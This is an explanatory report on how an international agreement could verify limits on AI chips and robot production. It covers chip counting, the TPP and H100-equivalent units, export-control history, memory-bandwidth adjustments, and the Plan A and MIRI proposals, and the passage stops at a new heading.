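# Verifying limits on AI compute and robot production

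## What an agreement limiting compute and robots would have to check

States that want to limit artificial intelligence need to limit something that outsiders can count. Most proposals would limit the chips that train and run AI systems, and a few would also limit robots, through which AI could act in factories and elsewhere. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps such an agreement. It is separate from enforcement, which is what the other parties do about a breach. No public agreement between states yet limits chips or robots, so there are only proposals to examine. One of the most detailed is a scenario that runs to 2040.

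### Why chips can stand in for capability

An AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of simple arithmetic operations in parallel. An AI model consists of numbers called weights, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. Developers train a model by running data through it and repeatedly making small adjustments to the weights to improve its outputs. Running the trained model, which engineers call inference, takes the same kind of arithmetic but far less of it per use. Engineers count this work in floating-point operations (FLOP) and call the capacity to do it compute. A common measure for a mixed collection of chips is H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same compute. US export controls use a different measure, total processing performance, which is a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the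 operation.

One argument for counting chips is that frontier developers cannot do without them, which the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists first among its reasons for intervening on compute. Developers also need chips in large quantities. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study by researchers at Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that the compute behind the most notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, mainly because developers built bigger machines. By early 2025 the leading machines held more than 100,000 chips and cost billions of dollars. Hardware on that scale is easier to detect than an algorithm, which fits on a memory stick, because it occupies buildings, draws power and leaves invoices.

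Only a few companies design AI chips, among them Nvidia in the US and Huawei in China, and only a few factories can make them, as Scott Alexander points out in *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on a proposal to which he contributed. The count can mostly exclude phones and laptops. An Nvidia H100 costs about $40,000, and hundreds of small chips wired together are a poor substitute for one, because delays between them and a shortage of memory waste much of their nominal power. Alexander makes this argument in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* to answer readers who fear they would need a licence for a laptop.

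Compute is only a proxy for capability, though. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, observe that better algorithms and data keep raising the capability of models trained at a given scale. A fixed limit on chips will therefore restrict capability less each year. Alexander raises the worst case, in which a dangerous system would one day need no more hardware than a university department owns. Any country could then hide enough machines to build one, so even a very good count of chips would no longer be reassuring.

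### Four questions

A verifier may have to answer much the same four questions about chips and robots: how many exist, how many are being made, where they are, and what their owners do with them.

Inspectors would need to know both the stock of chips and robots, which is the number that exist at a given date, and the flow, which is the number that factories produce or owners retire over a period. A census of every data centre becomes outdated as new chips are shipped, and this happens quickly when production is growing fast. Even perfect records of factory output don't cover the chips that were shipped before inspections began.

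If the location of the chips is known, somebody can go there and check the count. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses two ways to establish location. Inspectors can visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras to make sure that none leave. States could start this immediately if they are willing to let inspectors in. Alternatively, a mechanism on each chip could prove its location remotely, which is less intrusive on site but far more technically demanding.

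Use is the hardest of the four to observe from outside. The same chips can answer customers' questions one week and train a forbidden model the next without any change in their number or location. Checking what a chip computes requires separate techniques, which also depend on the count, since nobody can monitor a chip without knowing that it exists. What follows covers how many chips and robots exist, how fast factories are making them and where they are.

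The agreement's purpose determines how accurate the answers have to be. Two recent proposals, both based on a deal between the US and China, show how much the required accuracy can vary.

### Plan A: growth under a cap

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. This year-by-year scenario is meant as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the US and China make a deal in 2029, and superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at every kind of thinking, arrives in 2040. Without the deal, it would have arrived in 2030, according to the announcement (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026).

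Kokotajlo gives the plan four principles in an interview recorded that July, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The parties ban the very rapid advances that would follow once AI automates AI research, publish what goes on in their research data centres, and let other companies and countries catch up. They also keep the build-up reversible. If the deal collapses, the data centres built under it are to be shut down with kill switches that the rival holds, or destroyed by the rival in third countries, where it can do so without starting a war. This last principle makes the location of compute part of the agreement, because a country cannot credibly threaten compute that it cannot find.

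Alexander describes three steps for checking compliance. First, the two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, with auditors at the designers and factories. Second, they would locate all existing chips using customer records and the size and power draw of large data centres. Third, they would move the chips to licensed sites that the other side may audit. Each country would regulate its own companies, without a global regulator, and everyone could verify the result. 80,000 Hours estimates that the initial verification hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and that verification would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Alexander thinks the monitoring technology is one to two years from being ready.

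Plan A allows compute to grow, but accounts of the permitted rate differ. The summary that 80,000 Hours published with the interview describes nations "capping growth at one doubling per year" through cap-and-trade, a scheme in which the parties fix a total, issue permits adding up to it and let holders sell any they don't need. A passage from the scenario, quoted in the review *Plan A by AI 2040*, caps robot and compute production at fourfold annual growth, or two doublings. In the interview, the whole economy also roughly doubles every year, so the summary's single doubling could refer to that rather than to compute.

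Inspectors need to know whether such a cap limits annual production or the total stock, because the same multiple allows different numbers of new chips. Suppose a country owns 10 million H100-equivalents, made 5 million of them last year and retires none. A treaty that lets annual production grow fourfold allows 20 million new ones this year. A treaty that lets the stock grow fourfold allows 30 million, and one that lets the stock double allows 10 million. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A explains in detail how governments would see all use of compute but contains no procedures for making decisions. This is a serious gap if the cap changes every year, because someone has to announce the number that inspectors check against.

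The authors give something like Plan A only a 5 to 20% chance of happening. Others reject the premise. In Zvi Mowshowitz's survey of responses, *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the scenario so implausible that he is unsure where to begin. For someone who expects no superintelligence, a cap on chips has drawbacks and little benefit.

### The MIRI agreement: a halt

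Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligence built with present methods as a threat to human survival. Their draft agreement of November 2025 aims to stop progress towards it, for decades if necessary, while leaving today's AI applications in use. A coalition led by the US and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The ban would cover training at the scale of some existing models, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the open model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. They chose a low limit because, they argue, nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and setting the limit too high would be a worse mistake than setting it too low.

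The prohibition can be checked by tracking chips. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) together outside monitored facilities. Intelligence agencies and police would jointly search for existing chips, using supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, power consumption, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. The coalition would track new chips from production onwards. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could later take over some of that work and allow a wider range of uses. The agreement also restricts research, because algorithms would otherwise keep improving.

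If an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second and a developer gets half of that in practice, a group of 16, the ceiling for unmonitored chips, would reach 10²² FLOP in about two weeks. Such a group could well enter the range that requires approval, but it would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A hidden cluster of 1,000 would reach 10²⁴ in a little over three weeks, so the chip count has to be accurate enough to detect a thousand chips among millions.

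Plan A asks for less. According to Alexander, it estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips. 80,000 Hours gives a figure of about 99% for a slightly different quantity, the share of AI-relevant compute in large data centres that owners could declare. The remaining 1.5% in Plan A's estimate is still a lot of compute. If the total were 10 million H100-equivalents (again a worked example), it would be 150,000, comparable with the leading supercomputers of early 2025. Plan A accepts this gap because it calculates that a covert project of that size would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, and the open projects would keep moving ahead of it in the meantime.

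Under a halt, a covert project can gain on the open projects because they have stopped. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* therefore sees more risk from covert projects in a near-complete pause than in Plan A. However, Plan A publishes frontier algorithms, which a covert project could use, whereas MIRI's restrictions on research would leave it to make its own discoveries. How far this offsets the extra time a halt gives a covert project is unknown. Still, it seems safe to conclude that a halt meant to last for decades needs a more accurate count than a managed expansion meant to last for one decade.

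Supporters of Plan A and supporters of a shutdown are closer than their aims suggest. Nate Soares of MIRI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, doubts that Plan A would work as written but thinks that attempting it might produce evidence that would persuade leaders to shut development down. Plan A is sympathetic to a shutdown but doesn't recommend one, on the grounds that it would probably be unstable and hard to sell. Both approaches would need many of the same systems for counting chips.

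### Why some proposals would limit robots too

Limiting chips limits how much thinking AI systems can do, but it does not directly limit how much they can build, carry or fight. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes a path on which AI first directs human workers and later runs factories where robots replace them, including factories that make more robots. Physical production could then grow much faster than any workforce does today, and an advantage in production could become a military one. In Alexander's example, one country's economy grows at 150% a year and another's at 100%, so the ratio of the faster economy to the slower one increases about ninefold in ten years. Robots also affect the chip limit, because a country with enough of them could rebuild chip factories quickly if the agreement broke down.

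Plan A limits robots as well as compute. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes a passage that confines AI-enabled industry to special economic zones, with transparency and monitoring similar to those for data centres, and places robot production under the same fourfold growth cap as compute. Under the plan, the US has a cap of 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032, and demand exceeds supply by so much that a permit for one robot costs on the order of $200,000. A footnote that a reader copied out under the announcement by Kokotajlo and colleagues also refers to "severe limits on AI progress and robot production" that governments negotiate. MIRI's agreement, by contrast, regulates training, chips and research.

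A cap of fourfold annual growth in robot production is "severe" only relative to the growth expected in the scenario. It would let production double every six months, while Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* (April 2026) finds that production now doubles about every three years on average across categories. The cap would hardly constrain the industry today, and would start to limit production only if AI transformed manufacturing roughly as predicted in the scenario. That leaves time to set up a system for counting robots while the numbers are small. Epoch AI estimates that the supply of precision gears currently limits humanoid robot production to about 500,000 a year, some 30 times current output.

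The reviewer expects, with good reason, that the robot cap will be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. There is no obvious way to divide the total. The reviewer thinks that a per-person allowance would cut into China's lead, while the US would object to caps based on the number of robots each country already has. The parties would also disagree about what counts as a robot. Political pressure in the US might come before 2032, since the reviewer's median date for a large shock to employment is 2031. The reviewer suggests leaving robots out of the main agreement and adding them a year or two later. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025), detailed regulation of mobile AI-enabled devices also faces severe political difficulty in sensitive fields such as weapons. A limit on factory robots would avoid some of this difficulty, but only if inspectors could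 tell factory robots from military ones.

### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

On 25 September, after President Trump's summit with President Xi, Washington announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In its statement a day later, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

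A wider group of countries has formed around a Chinese proposal. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia and Brazil among the founding members, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. As of early October 2026, none of these steps is publicly known to include a limit on compute or robots. An incident channel helps governments talk after something has gone wrong, but it gives neither side a number to check or a right to enter the other's data centres.

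## Choosing a unit for processing power

An agreement that capped the number of chips would not cap compute for long, because each generation of chips is faster than the last. Suppose a country may own a million AI chips and each performs 300 trillion operations per second. If its companies replace them one for one with Nvidia H100s, which perform about 990 trillion, the country's compute more than triples while the number of chips stays the same. The word "chip" is also unclear, since manufacturers can put several pieces of silicon into one package. US officials once considered rating computers by counting their processors. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), a rule from the office that runs US export controls, the alternatives they considered all raised problems of definition or required more confidential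 data from vendors. A cap on compute therefore has to add up the processing power of the chips, which requires choosing a unit.

### Operations, precision and TPP

Computers store most non-whole numbers as digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of such numbers. Numerical precision is the number of bits (binary digits) the computer uses for each number. Scientific simulations commonly use 64 bits, but AI developers can use 16 or 8 because neural networks tolerate small rounding errors. Numbers with fewer bits need less circuitry, so a chip can usually process more of them per second.

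Total processing performance (TPP) combines speed and precision in one figure. The formula in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and these computations make up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. Each one counts as two operations by industry convention, so the formula includes a 2. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. If a chip has several processing units, its TPP is the sum of theirs.

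An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 495 trillion multiply-accumulates, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. Scher and colleagues use this figure to define the H100-equivalent in their draft agreement, so any other chip can be converted by dividing its TPP by 15,840. A chip with a TPP of 4,800, the level at which the 2023 US rule controls data-centre chips of any size, counts as 0.30 of an H100.

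The draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities equals 253,440 TPP, and any larger group is a "covered chip cluster". Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly to fit their limits on training. They calculate that 16 H100s working with 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed would take 7.3 days to reach the approval limit of 10²² operations and two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴, half the times given earlier for 16-bit numbers. Raising the limit would make prohibited training faster, but lowering it would make enforcement harder, because they expect that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may already be quite difficult to find. They say the limit might still need to be lowered to 8.

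### What to include in the sum

TPP is a peak speed, which a chip would reach only if all its arithmetic circuits were busy all the time. An inspector can look it up, because the Bureau of Industry and Security uses the highest figure the manufacturer claims, so nobody has to agree on a test program. Chips run slower in practice, and Scher and colleagues call half of peak speed a realistic but optimistic assumption for training. The shortfall varies with the chip's design, its software and the network around it, so negotiators can't correct for it by raising the cap by the same factor for everyone. A country whose chips reach 50% of their peak would get two-thirds more work under the same cap than a country whose chips reach 30%.

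Measuring the speed that owners actually achieve would remove this unfairness, but it would create a worse problem because the owner would have to run the test and would benefit from a poor result. Better software would also raise the count even if the chips had not changed. Peak speed is therefore the better choice for a treaty, even though it overstates what every country can do.

But a treaty cannot rely on manufacturers' claims as heavily as export controls do. Sellers normally want to advertise a fast chip, whereas under a cap a low rating would let their customers own more chips. Independent testing would help. Under a US rule published in the Federal Register (2026) in January, certain chips can go to China only after a laboratory has confirmed their specifications, which it may do by testing a representative sample it picks itself. The laboratory must be headquartered in the US, have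 no financial stake in the sale and be free of Chinese control. China would hardly accept those terms for a count of its own chips, so a treaty would need laboratories that both sides trust, or two sets of tests. The tests should measure the hardware's maximum performance, since an owner may be able to change the speed settings after delivery.

The choice of precision is harder. Because the formula multiplies by bit length, a chip that runs twice as fast on numbers half as long has the same TPP in both formats. If the formats give different results, the highest one counts. This is a reasonable way to compare chips designed for different formats if an 8-bit operation is worth half as much as a 16-bit one. In AI training it may be worth more, because if a developer can train the same model with 8-bit numbers, each 8-bit operation replaces a 16-bit one.

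Two hypothetical chips, A and B, each perform 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second. With 8-bit numbers, chip A is no faster, but chip B performs 2,000 trillion. Both have a TPP of 16,000, even though chip B can train a model in 8-bit numbers twice as fast. Rating chips only by their 16-bit speed would not solve this, because a company could design a chip that was slow at 16 bits and very fast at 8, and it would hardly count toward a limit on processing power.

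The MIRI agreement contains a mismatch of this kind. Scher and colleagues count every 8-bit operation in a training run as a full operation, but in TPP it counts half as much as a 16-bit one. How long a cluster of 16 H100-equivalents takes to reach a training limit therefore depends on the number format. Suppose developers learned to train well with 4-bit numbers, on chips that process them four times as fast as 16-bit numbers. A cluster at the ceiling, running at half its peak, would then perform 10²⁴ operations in about one year, instead of two with 8-bit numbers (again a worked example), although its TPP had not changed. The unit's treatment of precision will probably go out of date first.

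Sparsity is less contentious. A grid of numbers is sparse if many of its entries are zero, and some chips can save time by skipping those entries. The US formula and the MIRI definition both use a chip's dense speed, which it can reach without skipping zeros. An inspector who used sparse speeds for some chips and dense speeds for others would be comparing different things. If skipping zeros doubled a chip's advertised speed, for instance, it would also double its apparent TPP. The dense count would be too low only if developers found ways to train large models mainly on sparse grids, and the technical body running the agreement could watch published research for that.

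#### Single chips or clusters

For a national cap, the simplest method is to add up the TPP of every chip. Applicants for US export licences already do this for each item they ship, under instructions reproduced on CustomsMobile, which last checked them in August 2026. The instructions also include a method for calculating TPP for countries with their own allocation, so American officials have already drafted wording for national totals.

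Adding up the processing power of individual chips gives only a crude measure, because linked chips spend part of their time waiting for one another. Ten thousand chips in one hall can train a large model far better than the same chips scattered among a thousand offices, even though the total is the same. This error is tolerable for a national cap because the owners could later bring the scattered chips together.

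A limit on individual clusters needs a test of which chips count as part of the same cluster. The October 2022 US definition of a supercomputer uses physical volume. As KPMG quotes it, a system qualifies if it can perform 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet. That is roughly the volume of a hall 20 metres square and 3 metres high. An equally fast machine spread through a larger building could fall outside the definition.

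Scher and colleagues instead treat chips as one cluster if they are at the same site, work together on a task, or are connected by links that carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total. Internet connections outside data centres are slower than that, so ordinary users would not form a cluster by accident. Three servers with eight H100s each would count as a cluster if they were in the same building. The remaining gap is training divided among several small sites with slow links, which is one reason the threshold has to be low.

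#### Gaming cards and phones

Including every processor would make the total complete but almost useless. If a phone performs 35 trillion 8-bit operations per second, its TPP is 280, and a billion such phones would add 17.7 million H100-equivalents to the total. Nobody could train a frontier model on those phones, but uncertainty about their number could hide a very large data centre.

The Bureau of Industry and Security excludes chips with a TPP below 4,800 if the manufacturer neither designed nor marketed them for data centres. This exempts most consumer products, but it depends partly on how the seller describes the chip. The exclusion also applies to each chip separately, so 53 gaming cards just below the limit could all be excluded, even though together they would have slightly more TPP than 16 H100s.

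Scher and colleagues see no clear line between AI chips and others, so their draft also covers hardware that somebody could effectively repurpose for AI. A group of chips is covered only if it exceeds 16 H100-equivalents in total, so a few old games consoles would not count. The best compromise is probably to leave phones and gaming cards out of the national total and count them only where somebody assembles enough of them to form a covered cluster. Inspectors would then have no reason to survey households.

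### How earlier units became obsolete

Export-control officials have faced these choices before. For more than a decade before 2006, the US rated computers by composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. The threshold for national security controls was 260 until 1998, when the US raised it to 2,000.

By 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security considered CTP both hard to calculate and misleading. The formula counted operations on short numbers, which makers of cheap processors had added to handle sound and video. Including these operations could overstate a machine's capacity for scientific work by up to a factor of two. CTP also arguably understated the performance of vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once and which mattered more for national security. A cluster of ordinary processors could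 therefore receive the same rating as a much more useful machine.

The replacement was adjusted peak performance (APP), on which the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate export controls, agreed in December 2005. It counts only 64-bit operations and gives different weights to the two kinds of processor:

APP = 0.9 × peak speed of vector processors + 0.3 × peak speed of other processors

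The result is in weighted teraflops when speeds are given in trillions of operations per second. The new threshold was 0.75 weighted teraflops, which a vector machine reached at about 0.83 trillion operations per second and a cluster of ordinary processors at 2.5 trillion. The weights were a compromise between peak and achieved speed. Officials derived them from the performance of both kinds of machine on a range of applications, and described the 0.3 weight for ordinary processors as a rough approximation.

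APP was a better measure of the machines that worried officials in 2006, but a poor one for AI. A chip can perform hundreds of trillions of 16-bit operations per second and still have a low APP, because the formula doesn't count those operations. Officials had excluded short operations because they thought these distorted the measure, but AI developers later needed similar ones. General computers also kept getting faster, and by October 2023 the US had raised its threshold for them to 70 weighted teraflops, 93 times the 2006 level.

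In October 2022 the US introduced controls on AI chips, using a measure that multiplied operations per second by bit length. Companies pointed out that there were several ways to count the operations, and the Bureau of Industry and Security agreed that its instructions were not precise enough. It had also learned that some chips not covered by the controls could train AI models nearly as well as those that were. A year later it replaced the measure with TPP, and specified that the formula uses peak figures and excludes sparse speeds.

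The bureau added a second measure, performance density, to stop buyers from getting round the limit by using many smaller data-centre chips. Performance density is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's logic silicon, counting only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more falls into the most tightly controlled group if its density is at least 5.92. For example, a chip with a TPP of 2,000 on 300 square millimetres has a density of 6.7 and belongs to that group. A chip with the same TPP on 800 square millimetres has a density of 2.5 and is not controlled under either measure.

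A treaty that caps total TPP has less need for performance density, a measure that corrects a weakness of limits on single chips. Under a total cap, ten small chips use up as much of the allowance as one chip ten times as powerful. But TPP doesn't account for memory bandwidth, which the January 2026 rule in the Federal Register already limits alongside a TPP limit of 21,000.

### How a unit shapes what companies build

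Companies will design chips to suit whatever unit the parties choose, much as navies designed ships to suit the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The treaty capped the total tonnage of the largest warships, measured in "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for sea with its crew, weapons and ammunition but without fuel or reserve boiler water. A navy could load more fuel for long voyages without using up its allowance, but every extra tonne of armour or guns counted against it.

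R Street's *AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from a US think tank, describes how the signatories planned their fleets around the treaty for about a decade before Japan withdrew in 1934 and built without limits. The commentary also argues that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, because no count of a model's parameters (its weights) tracks its capability. This objection is fair for limits on models but weaker for limits on chips, because inspectors can rate a chip from its specifications, and tonnage was itself only a rough guide to how well a ship could fight.

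A cap measured in TPP would not count memory or the links between chips. Companies would therefore have good reason to add more of both per unit of arithmetic, and to favour the number formats that train models fastest for a given TPP. The average H100-equivalent would then become more useful each year, even if the official total did not change. A unit that worked well in the first year of an agreement would need correcting within a few years.

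### Revising the unit without reopening the agreement

Under the MIRI draft, a technical body proposes new definitions, and either the US or China can veto them. In urgent cases, the body's director-general can immediately change the limits on training or the size of a covered cluster, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both governments approve it. Scher and colleagues do not extend this fast procedure to the definition of the unit, which is probably wise, since a new unit would change how much compute each country may own.

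Suppose two countries each own chips that count as 100 units under the old formula. Under a better formula, the first country's chips still count as 100 units, but the second's count as 120. If the parties raise both caps to 110, the first country gains room for new chips and the second is in breach, so the second would almost certainly veto the change.

The US conversion from CTP to APP offers only limited guidance. For several lesser thresholds, the Bureau of Industry and Security found a chip at the old limit, calculated its APP and rounded up. One limit of 6 million operations per second, about the performance of an Intel 386 processor, became 0.00001 weighted teraflops. The method is quick, but a different chip at the same old limit might have produced a different new limit. This matters much more when two rivals share a cap than when one government sets its own rules.

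Giving each chip model a fixed value when it first enters the count would be safer. The treaty would state the cap in units, and an annex would contain the formula and a public list of values. The technical body would review the formula every year, and any new version would apply only to models listed after it was announced. Older chips would keep their values until they were retired, so a revision could not put any country in breach. Errors from the old values would shrink as owners replaced those chips, which Scher and colleagues expect to happen within a few years.

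The parties might disagree about the value of a new chip model. Until they agreed, the chip could count at its fastest speed in any format, with every operation weighted as if it used 16 bits. An H100 would count double under this provisional rule, so a country that wanted to install a new chip would have a reason to negotiate. If a discovery made existing chips more dangerous, the director-general could use the 30-day procedure to lower the limit on unmonitored clusters without changing the chips' values.

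All the limits that use the unit should be in the same annex. When the US raised its main CTP threshold from the 1990s on, officials repeatedly overlooked a related figure of 500 elsewhere in the regulations, and it was still there in 2006.

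## Adjusting the unit for memory bandwidth and security features

Total processing performance (TPP) does not measure how fast a chip can fetch data from its memory, or how easily its owner could move it to an undeclared site. A treaty could account for both with an adjusted compute unit, which corrects processing power for memory bandwidth and counts a chip for less if outsiders can check its location or use. Negotiators should keep this discount small because it depends on guesses about security, whereas the bandwidth correction rests on well-understood engineering.

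### Arithmetic and memory

An AI chip does its arithmetic in one place and keeps most of a model's weights in another, usually in stacks of memory beside the processor. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data the chip can move between the two each second. Engineers estimate how long a job will take with the roofline rule:

time = the larger of (operations ÷ peak speed) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

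The rule uses the larger figure instead of the sum because a chip can fetch its next data while it works on the last.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each new token, the chip typically reads every weight from memory but does only about two operations with it, a multiplication and an addition. For example, a model with 30 billion 16-bit weights takes up 60 gigabytes. An H100 can move about 3.35 terabytes a second, so reading the weights takes 18 milliseconds, while the 60 billion operations take 0.06 milliseconds. The arithmetic circuits are therefore idle more than 99% of the time, and doubling their speed would not produce text any faster.

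Reading a prompt is different, because all of its tokens are available at the start. If the prompt has 2,000 tokens, the chip can read each weight once and use it 2,000 times. Reading the weights still takes 18 milliseconds, but the arithmetic now takes 121, so the arithmetic determines the speed. Training is similar, because the text already exists and developers feed it through the model in large batches.

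Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers when US rules limited processing power but not memory bandwidth. It performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, 15% of the H100's speed, and moves about 4 terabytes per second, 119% of the H100's bandwidth. In the same example, the H20 would produce a token in 15 milliseconds, slightly faster than the H100, but would take 810 milliseconds to read the prompt, nearly seven times as long as the H100.

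Companies can make better use of the arithmetic circuits by generating text for many users at once, because the chip then reads the weights once for all of them. In this example, an H100 would need about 300 simultaneous users before the arithmetic took as long as reading the weights, and an H20 would need 37. However, the chip also stores intermediate results for each conversation and must read those separately for each user. If these results took up one gigabyte per user, 20 users would fill the space that the weights leave in an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. Memory therefore often still limits text generation even in a busy data centre.

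Bandwidth also matters for training. Developers now do part of their training by having a model make many attempts at a problem and reinforcing the successful ones, which involves generating a lot of text. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* adds that higher bandwidth helps developers train larger models and use "mixture of experts" designs, in which only some of the weights are used for each token.

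### Three counts of a million H20s

A verifier would count a million H20s as 150,000 H100-equivalents if it measured only TPP, and as 1.19 million if it measured only memory bandwidth. One compromise is the equal-weight geometric mean of the two H20-to-H100 ratios, √(0.15 × 1.19) ≈ 0.42, which gives about 420,000 H100-equivalents. The table applies the same calculation to two other chips, using specifications from *BIS Reverses Course*, an article by the data-centre contractor Introl.

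| Chip | TPP relative to H100 | Bandwidth relative to H100 | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 1.19 | 0.42 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1.00 | 1.43 | 1.20 |
| AMD MI325X | 1.31 | 1.79 | 1.53 |

The H200 is a milder case of the same problem. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* describes it as essentially a memory-heavy version of the H100. Under a cap measured in TPP, a country could replace every H100 with an H200 and gain 43% more memory bandwidth without changing its official total.

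The geometric mean is convenient because doubling either ratio has the same effect on the score, but the roofline rule doesn't imply that the two ratios should have equal weight. Calculating the score from an actual mix of work gives a different answer. Suppose an H100 spends half its time on work limited by arithmetic speed and half on work limited by memory bandwidth. An H20 doing the same mix would take 0.5 ÷ 0.15 + 0.5 ÷ 1.19, or about 3.75 times as long, so a million H20s would count as about 270,000 H100s. If the H100 spent only a fifth of its time on arithmetic-limited work, the million H20s would count as about 500,000 H100s. The parties would have to agree on a standard mix, and each would prefer the one that gave its own chips the lowest score.

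The choice should depend on the purpose of the cap. MIRI's halt mainly concerns training, for which TPP is a reasonable measure. A managed expansion such as Plan A must also account for how many AI researchers a country could run at once, which depends heavily on bandwidth. *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI Futures Project's previous scenario, AI 2027, uses both measures. It defines H100-equivalents by TPP alone and calls this a strong proxy for inference too, but it uses memory bandwidth to calculate how much inference compute research agents need. The equal-weight mean used above is only an illustration and does not come from Plan A.

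Chips that use a different kind of memory are also hard to score. Most AI chips keep the weights in DRAM, the type of memory used in the stacks beside the processor. Some newer designs rely on SRAM, a faster memory built into the processor. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the bandwidth of the external stacks is a poor measure of how such chips perform. The geometric mean would give a chip with no external memory a score of zero, however fast it was, because its bandwidth ratio would be zero. Counting SRAM bandwidth for every chip would not fix this, because ordinary AI chips also contain some SRAM for temporary storage. A technical body would have to test the unusual designs on standard workloads.

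### Bandwidth in US export controls

The H20's TPP is about 2,400, half the main limit in the 2023 US rule. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the speed of its links to other chips) or a combination of the two. The government had thus started to control a chip for how fast it moves data, even though its TPP was below the limit.

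Digital Watch's *Trump's potential Nvidia deal with China raises national security risks* reports that the stop on sales ended later in 2025, when the Commerce Department started issuing H20 licences under an arrangement that gave the government a share of the revenue. President Trump called the chip obsolete, which may be fair for its arithmetic performance, but its memory bandwidth was still higher than the H100's.

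In August 2025 the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) proposed something closer to a national cap. Its letter to the Commerce Department recommended keeping China's total computing power to 10% of the American level. Officials would adjust the limit on chip sales using an annual intelligence assessment of what China could make itself. The committee wanted to define each generation of chips by four measures that export officials already used: TPP, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth. These are sensible things to measure, but officials would need a formula for combining them to express China's computing power as a percentage of America's.

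The US rule on H200 exports limits processing performance and memory bandwidth separately, so it needs no conversion between them. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell the H200 and MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra, a legal news service. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse such licences. They now consider each application on its merits if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. A chip with a very low TPP is not allowed any more bandwidth. The MI325X narrowly meets both limits, with a TPP of 20,800 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second.

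Exports of each product to China may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to customers for use in the US. The rule sets this limit in aggregate TPP but applies it to each product separately, so nobody has to decide how many H200s equal one MI325X. A treaty covering whole national stocks would have to make such comparisons.

Treaty drafters could still copy much of the rule's wording. The rule counts the bandwidth between the processor and all of its DRAM, whether the memory is in the same package or elsewhere on the board. Bandwidth to memory that the chip reaches through its links to other devices may count as interconnect bandwidth instead, but every connection has to appear under one heading or the other. Applicants must declare both figures, along with memory capacity and peak power consumption, and explain any change in a model's specifications since its launch. The rule sets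 no ceiling on interconnect bandwidth, so a treaty that capped memory bandwidth would need to guard against designs that moved fast memory onto the interconnect, where it would not count toward the cap.

### Mixed fleets

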